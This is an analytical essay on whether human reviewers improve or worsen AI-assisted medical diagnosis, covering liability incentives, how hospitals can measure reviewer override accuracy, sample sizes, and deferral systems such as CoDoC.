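His account of what people can do is too pessimistic for some settings. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, for example, were less likely to follow the program when its displayed score was wrong. But his point about legitimacy holds even if some reviewers are competent, as long as institutions count them as a safeguard without measuring what they catch, as the American exemption for decision support allows. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar complaint that many people treat human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI.

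The usual defence of human review is that the reviewer does more than correct errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes several purposes, including giving reasons for a decision, treating the person affected with dignity, and having someone to hold accountable. On this view, a patient should be able to contest a diagnosis with someone who can change it, and a named person should answer for the result.

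This is a good argument for giving patients access to a responsible person, but a weaker one for having that person review every case. A patient who doubts a diagnosis could ask a doctor to reconsider it, while the machine's other answers would go unreviewed. But patients mostly contest bad news. Someone wrongly given a clear result has little reason to complain, so a right to contest diagnoses would do little to find missed disease.

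### How liability affects the reviewer's choice

A doctor deciding whether to override a machine may also consider which choice is easier to defend in court. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) explain in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* that American malpractice law generally judges doctors by the standard of care, meaning what a competent colleague would have done. Doctors who follow ordinary practice are fairly safe even if the machine correctly recommended something unusual, but they may be liable if they follow unusual advice that proves wrong. This encourages them to use the machine mainly to confirm what they already intended to do.

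Jurors may be more tolerant of doctors who follow AI than this suggests. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice on treatment. Participants judged the doctor more reasonable for accepting advice to give standard care, but rejecting advice to give non-standard care provided no similar protection. Participants only read scenarios, so the study is limited evidence of what a jury would decide after hearing lawyers and expert witnesses.

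The conflict with accuracy can be put in a formula. Let m be the probability that the machine is right in a particular yes-or-no dispute. Let W be the cost to the doctor of accepting a wrong answer, and R the cost to the doctor of rejecting a right one. Overriding is safer for the doctor if

m < W/(W + R).

If both mistakes are equally bad for the patient, the doctor should override only when m is below 50%. Unequal legal costs move the threshold:

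| Cost to the doctor | Doctor is safer overriding when m is below | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes cost the same | 50% | None |
| Accepting a wrong answer costs three times as much | 75% | Doctor rejects some answers that are probably right |
| Rejecting a right answer costs three times as much | 25% | Doctor accepts some answers that are probably wrong |

In 100 disputes where the machine has a 60% chance of being right, a doctor in the second row would override it every time and be right in about 40. Accepting the machine's answers would give about 60 correct diagnoses.

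Legal risk also depends on which way the radiologist overrides the machine. If they dismiss a mark that later proves to be cancer, the machine's record may show exactly what they rejected. A needless recall is less likely to lead to a lawsuit. Liability may therefore discourage radiologists from dismissing marks even when doing so would improve accuracy. This can still benefit patients if a missed cancer is much worse than a false alarm.

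In a survey reported by the AMA (2026), physicians ranked clear liability frameworks above other regulatory measures for building trust in AI. On 29 October, the association proposed its own framework, which divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems (Bruce, 2026). The AMA also objects to indemnification clauses, the contract terms that settle who pays when a patient sues.

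On 9 November the AMA went further. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA will seek laws protecting physicians from liability when they decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation. Such a law would help a doctor who knows a decisive fact that the machine lacks. But it would also lower R for doctors who are wrong, making it safer for them to reverse the machine's correct answers.

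The same policy would make the vendor liable when a defective product harms a patient, which lowers W. The two changes could balance out if doctors had equal protection for both mistakes. Their protection would probably be unequal, because even a very accurate machine sometimes gives a wrong answer without being defective. A doctor who accepted that answer might still face a claim, while one who rejected a correct answer would have the new protection.

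## How to decide whether to keep, narrow or remove human review

A hospital can find out whether its reviewers raise or lower accuracy by recording three things for each case: the machine's answer before anyone sees it, the final answer, and the true diagnosis as established by the reference standard. If it stores only the final answer, nobody can later tell whether a correct diagnosis came from the machine or from a reviewer who corrected the machine's mistake.

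The hospital should also store the software version and the machine's score, not just its yes-or-no result. With the score, the hospital can work out how the machine would have done at a different cutoff, which matters if the hospital would change the cutoff after removing the reviewer.

### The measurement table

In a yes-or-no diagnosis, each case belongs in one of four cells. For the running reviewer, who catches 60% of the machine's mistakes and reverses 4% of its correct answers, 1,000 cases from a machine with a 5% error rate look like this:

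| | Reviewer keeps the answer | Reviewer overrides it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 912 | 38 | 950 |
| Machine wrong | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 932 | 68 | 1,000 |

The error rate e is 50/1,000, the catch rate h is 30/50, the false reversal rate f is 38/950, and override precision is 30/68, or 44%. If there are many possible diagnoses, the hospital must also count cases where the reviewer replaced one wrong answer with another.

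The hospital can tell whether review helps from the 68 overrides alone, because in the other 932 cases the final answer is the machine's. But it can't calculate e or h from them, because the 20 machine mistakes that the reviewer accepted are somewhere among the 932. The hospital also needs to know how many such mistakes there are, because a better reviewer might be worth having if there are many, but no reviewer could add much if there are almost none.

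Following up every accepted case would be expensive, so the hospital can take a random sample. If it follows up all the overrides and a tenth of the accepted cases, then in 8,300 cases it would find about 249 corrections among the overrides and 17 accepted mistakes in the sample. Those 17 represent about 170 mistakes among all the accepted cases, so the catch rate is about 60%. If the hospital forgot to multiply the 17 by ten, it would calculate a catch rate of 94%.

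Dismissals and additions need separate tables, and so does each important group of patients.

### How many cases it takes

Review lowers accuracy in a yes-or-no diagnosis if override precision is below 50%. The running reviewer's precision, P, is 44.1%. To have an 80% chance of telling that apart from 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, a hospital needs

n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(P × (1 − P))]² / (0.5 − P)² ≈ 565 overrides.

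Overrides make up 6.8% of cases, so this would require about 8,300 cases. Some doctors are better at overriding than others, so a hospital with only a few reviewers would need more cases before applying the result to future reviewers.

A trial that randomly assigned patients to the machine alone or to the machine with a reviewer would need about 25,000 patients to detect the same difference of 0.8 points. An analysis of the records needs fewer because it compares both answers on the same patient. But only a trial can show whether review changes what happens to patients afterwards.

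If override precision were exactly 50%, the 8,300 cases would still show that review probably adds or loses no more than about six correct diagnoses per 1,000. The hospital could then decide on other grounds, such as cost or what patients want.

Small groups are much harder to judge. If one patient in ten belongs to a group, and its members have the same rates as everyone else, it takes about 83,000 cases to collect 565 overrides from that group. Several hospitals could pool their records if they use the same software in the same way.

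Review also usually takes more data to evaluate as the machine's errors become rarer, but not for every question. If the reviewer in the running example keeps the same habits with a machine that has a 1% error rate, override precision falls to 13%, and about 260 cases would be enough to show that review is harmful. If the reviewer instead becomes more selective and makes a fifth as many overrides, still at 44% precision, showing harm would take about 41,500 cases. The catch rate always becomes harder to measure as errors become rarer, because it can be measured only on the machine's mistakes. Collecting 100 mistakes takes 2,000 cases at a 5% error rate, 10,000 at 1% and 100,000 at 0.1%.

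A hospital could measure the catch rate sooner by giving reviewers a test set of old cases that includes 100 known machine errors. If they caught 60% of the errors, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way. Reviewers may look harder during a test than in routine work, so the measured rate is probably higher than their usual one.

Mistakes in the reference standard also matter more when the machine is very accurate. If the machine and the reference standard are each independently wrong in 1% of cases, about half of the machine's apparent errors are errors in the reference standard. Before ending human review of such a machine, the hospital should have someone re-examine the cases where the machine seems to be wrong.

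### Whether the reviewer knows anything the machine doesn't

Reviewers can have useful knowledge even if their overrides do harm. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test for this. It works as follows:

1. Pair up patients whose inputs to the machine are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the doctors' mistakes across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair and, if it lands heads, swap the doctors' decisions for the two patients. Count the mistakes again.
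4. Repeat the shuffle many times, for example 1,000.
5. Work out how often the shuffled decisions contain no more mistakes than the real ones. If this happens in fewer than 5% of shuffles, the doctors probably know something that the machine's inputs leave out.

Suppose the machine has the same inputs for two patients, but only one of them turns out to need treatment. A doctor who knows nothing beyond those inputs will pick the wrong patient as often as the right one, so swapping the doctor's two decisions should help as often as it hurts. If swapping nearly always hurts across many such pairs, the doctor can tell these patients apart.

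Alur and colleagues tried the test on 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel, for whom physicians had to decide on hospital admission. The machine was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard formula that adds up points for nine characteristics such as pulse and blood pressure. Admission counted as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and was readmitted within 30 days.

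| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians decide | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The physicians were less accurate than either rule, but they knew something the score did not include. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the decisions would have added mistakes in 42 pairs and removed them in two. A result that lopsided would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 shuffles. This may be because physicians could ask whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and aren't part of the score.

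Alur and colleagues rightly conclude that a machine's greater accuracy isn't enough to justify automating a decision, but their result doesn't support letting physicians override the score freely. The swap made no difference in 956 of the 1,000 pairs, partly because physicians admitted nearly everyone. A hospital could find out what the physicians know and add it to the formula, or let them override the score only for that reason.

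A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. With only 100 pairs, the result for the same physicians narrowly missed statistical significance. The test also assumes that the doctor's decision doesn't affect the outcome, which is doubtful when admission can prevent a death. It works badly on images, because no two X-rays are identical, but a hospital can instead pair patients by the machine's score and test whether doctors add any information to it. The hospital should use readings that the doctors made before seeing the machine's answer.

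### Ways to narrow review

A hospital has several options between full review and none. The numbers of readings in this table are for 1,000 cases and are based on the examples in this section.

| Arrangement | When to consider it | Human readings |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer may only add findings | Additions help and dismissals harm | 885 |
| Reviewer may only dismiss findings | Dismissals help and additions harm | 115 |
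| Second reader checks each override | Another doctor can tell good overrides from bad ones | 1,068 |
| Machine defers selected cases | People are better on cases the hospital can identify in advance | 150 to 340 |
| Independent reading, with another person settling disagreements | Seeing the machine's answer harms judgement | 1,000 plus disagreements |
| Machine decides, with a random audit | Nobody adds enough to justify reading every case | 20 |

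#### Overrides in one direction

The readings in the first two rows come from the earlier example with 110 ill patients, in which the machine flagged 115 people and cleared 885. If a missed disease was as bad as a false alarm, the best choice was a reviewer who could only dismiss findings. If it was 20 times as bad, the best choice was a reviewer who could only add them.

That assumes the reviewer behaves the same way under the new rule. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, found that professional tennis officials, whose calls players can challenge, changed their behaviour. When a player challenges a call, a camera system called Hawk-Eye decides whether the ball landed in or out. Overturning a wrong "out" call is awkward because the call has already stopped the rally, and the umpire may have to decide whether to replay the point.

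After tournaments introduced these challenges, officials called more close balls in. Mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points for balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, and mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls up to 20 mm inside it. Tournaments didn't adopt the system at random, and here the machine was reviewing people, so the result doesn't predict how radiologists would behave. But it is a good reason to try a one-way rule and measure again, instead of estimating the rule's effect by deleting half of the old overrides from the records. Almog and colleagues calculate that ignoring the officials' response would understate the review system's value if both kinds of mistake were equally bad, but overstate it if a remaining wrong "in" call were more than about four times as bad as a remaining wrong "out" call.

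#### A second reader for each override

Having a second reader check each override is close to arbitration, except that the first reader may already have seen the machine's answer. The reviewer in the running example makes 30 correct overrides and 38 wrong ones per 1,000 cases, a net loss of eight correct answers. If the second reader upholds 80% of the correct overrides and 40% of the wrong ones, review fixes 24 errors and introduces about 15, a net gain of about nine. If the second reader still upholds 80% of the correct overrides but 70% of the wrong ones, review has a net loss of about three.

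The second reader must be at least 1.27 times as likely to uphold a good override as a bad one. In Berger and colleagues' reanalysis of ten datasets, the ratio for independent tie-breakers was about 1.6, which would turn this reviewer's loss into a gain of about three. That gain is small and might disappear in a hospital where the second reader knows which answer came from a colleague, so it would be safer to show both answers without saying where each came from.

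#### Reading before seeing the machine's answer

Independent readings prevent the machine's answer from influencing the reader and provide data for the test of added knowledge. They may not improve the final decision if the same person then sees the machine's answer and makes the decision. In the heart-sound experiment, people who judged first caught fewer of the failing machine's errors. The evidence is better when someone else settles any disagreement, as in Berger and colleagues' confirmation tree.

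A hospital could also show the machine's advice only in some cases. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tested several kinds of advice in an online experiment in which people made 25 imaginary hiring decisions. The most successful design was based on the assumption that people follow advice mainly when they are unsure, and was meant to help in those cases. People who received this advice did better than both people without advice and the best algorithm alone. Imaginary hiring decisions are very different from diagnosis, but the result suggests that changing the advice can sometimes work better than changing who decides.

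#### Machine decisions with a random audit

The daily check of 20 random cases can reveal a sudden, widespread failure almost immediately, but gradual changes take longer to find. For the same 80% chance of detection as before, the check needs about 185 cases, or just over nine days, to detect a doubling of the error rate from 5% to 10%. It needs about 2,550 cases, or more than four months, to detect a rise to 6.25%, the level at which review in the running example would neither help nor harm.

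The sample must include patients whom the machine called healthy, because diseases it missed may otherwise stay hidden. The hospital can add cases from groups it is worried about, but it should weight them correctly when estimating the overall error rate.

### Choosing which cases to defer

*On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (C. K. Chow, 1970) gives the simplest deferral rule. The machine estimates the probability of each possible answer and hands over the case if even its best answer is too uncertain. If a mistake counts as a loss of 1 and a handover as a loss of d, the machine should hand over a case when its chance of being wrong is greater than d. For example, if a human is wrong on 8% of the cases handed over and each human reading adds a loss of 0.02, then d is 0.10, and the machine should decide only the cases in which it is at least 90% sure.

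Chow's rule treats the cost of deferral as the same in every case, although people are better at some cases than others. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a machine to predict when the human is more likely to be right than it is. The two rules can make opposite choices, as in this invented example with d at 0.20:

| Kind of scan | Machine's chance of being right | Human's chance of being right | Chow's rule | Learned deferral |
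|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 70% | 60% | Human decides | Machine decides |
| Unusual anatomy | 90% | 97% | Machine decides | Human decides |

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for grading liver scarring from CT scans. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the machine was better at diagnosing early scarring, so the system combines them. This reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%.

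The method used to select cases for human review can also greatly affect workload. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added a measure of the machine's uncertainty to learned deferral. For detecting fluid around the lungs, their version deferred 36% of patients to a human, while the ordinary version deferred 69%. Both had the same score on a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value.

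#### CoDoC

Many hospitals buy diagnostic software that they can't retrain. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes a system, CoDoC, that works with such software. It needs only the machine's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for a set of past cases. From these it estimates the scores at which the clinician is the better choice, and a setting controls how much it favours sensitivity over specificity. It smooths the estimates so that a few unusual cases don't determine the rule.

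Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 women from two English breast screening centres, 414 of whom had cancer within 39 months.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Machine alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC with the first reader, set for few false alarms | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC with the first reader, set for finding cancers | 72.6% | 91.8% |
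| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with two readers and arbitration, set for few false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The third row is good evidence that a less accurate reader can help a more accurate machine. The machine did better than the first reader on both measures, but giving that reader about 15% of cases improved the machine's results. Compared with the machine alone, this version would have raised about 660 fewer false alarms and missed about two more cancers. The version that found more cancers needed a reader for about 34% of cases.

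The last version needed 1.4 fewer readings per woman than ordinary double reading, a reduction of 66%. Dvijotham and colleagues also report 25% fewer false alarms, though the reduction is about 21% when calculated from the rounded specificities in the table.

CoDoC doesn't work with every machine. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it improved specificity for three of five commercial programs, and no deferral rule based on the score could have significantly improved the other two. The mammography results come from old records of readers who looked at every case in the ordinary way. Readers who knew they were getting only the difficult cases might do better or worse. Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical settings as hypothetical.

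### Designing the system from measured human responses

Testing every possible arrangement would take years, but in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) offer a shortcut that needs only one set of measurements. Two of them also worked on the chest X-ray experiment.

The method starts with a calibrated machine, which reports a probability x that the answer is yes. The designer shows x to people, lets them decide, and measures how often they are right at each value. This gives a curve, V(x). If the designer simply followed the machine, the answer would be right with probability x when x is above 50% and 1 − x when it is below. The machine should therefore decide by itself wherever

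V(x) < max(x, 1 − x),

and people should decide the rest. The shape of the curve also shows how much to tell them. If it is convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl, people should see the exact probability. Otherwise, it may be better to give them a vaguer signal, because people sometimes put in less effort when the machine seems sure.

Agarwal and colleagues tried this with online participants who judged whether statements were true, helped by OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. When the machine reported 50%, people were right about 62% of the time, so they added a lot. When it was confident, they did worse than they would have done by following it. The best policy was to let the machine decide when its probability was below 33% or above 69%. The second stage tested this policy and four others on new participants:

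| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Machine decides confident cases; people see its probability for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Machine decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its help | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
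| People decide everything without help | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The machine alone was right 73.3% of the time. Accuracy was slightly lower when people decided every case with its help, but higher when they decided only the uncertain cases. Showing them the machine's probability in those cases made almost no difference.

The method can also predict what happens when a hospital upgrades its software. Agarwal and colleagues combined the human responses from the first stage with the scores of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which could search the web:

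| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything with the machine's help | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division between machine and people | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases for people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Letting people make every decision would add 0.8 points with the older model but subtract 3.4 with the newer one. The best arrangement with the newer model would still include people, but it would hardly improve on the machine alone. These are predictions, because nobody reran the experiment with the newer model. They also depend on imperfect reference answers. When the researchers checked 20 apparent Sol errors, they found that the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

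The prediction assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. This assumption would typically fail if the person and the machine tend to notice the same things. In the fact-checking experiment, their judgements were only weakly correlated, but those of a radiologist and a program looking at the same scan may be much more strongly correlated. A hospital could still use the method to choose a promising arrangement, as long as it tests that arrangement before adopting it.

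### Changing the arrangement later

A hospital should repeat its measurements after each software update. It can start by running the new version on stored cases that have known diagnoses and that the manufacturer didn't use for training. This quickly gives the new error rate, but not the new h and f, which depend on how reviewers respond to the new version's answers.

A different mix of patients can change whether review helps or harms, even if the software and the reviewer stay the same. If a new clinic sends harder cases and the machine's error rate rises from 5% to 10%, the reviewer in the running example goes from a net loss of eight correct diagnoses per 1,000 cases to a net gain of 24.

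The hospital should decide in advance which results would lead to a change. Someone who looks at the data ten times as it accumulates, and acts the first time the result is significant, has about a 19% chance of a false alarm instead of 5%. For the running reviewer, and with equal weight on both mistakes, the rules might be:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Override precision is significantly below 50% after 565 overrides | Replace full review with a narrower arrangement |
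| The new arrangement is less accurate than the machine alone in a planned test | Let the machine decide, with a random audit |
| The audit shows an error rate significantly above 6.25% | Restore full review and measure h and f again |
| The machine gets five or more of the day's 20 audited cases wrong | Stop automated decisions and investigate |

If missed disease is worse than a false alarm, the hospital needs separate rules for dismissing the machine's findings and for adding new ones. The law may also require someone to keep the power to stop the machine or reverse its answers, whatever the measurements show.

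A hospital can restore human review only if it has enough doctors who can still do it. If each radiologist can review 50 scans a day, a hospital with 1,000 scans a day needs 20 radiologists. One that has kept only two can't restore full review right away, so it should decide beforehand whose scans those two would review first and where it would find more reviewers.

If doctors keep in practice by reading a random share of cases without the machine's answer, the hospital can use the same readings to measure their accuracy and look for knowledge that the machine lacks. It could also switch the machine off for a planned session every few months to check that the doctors could handle the work if it failed.
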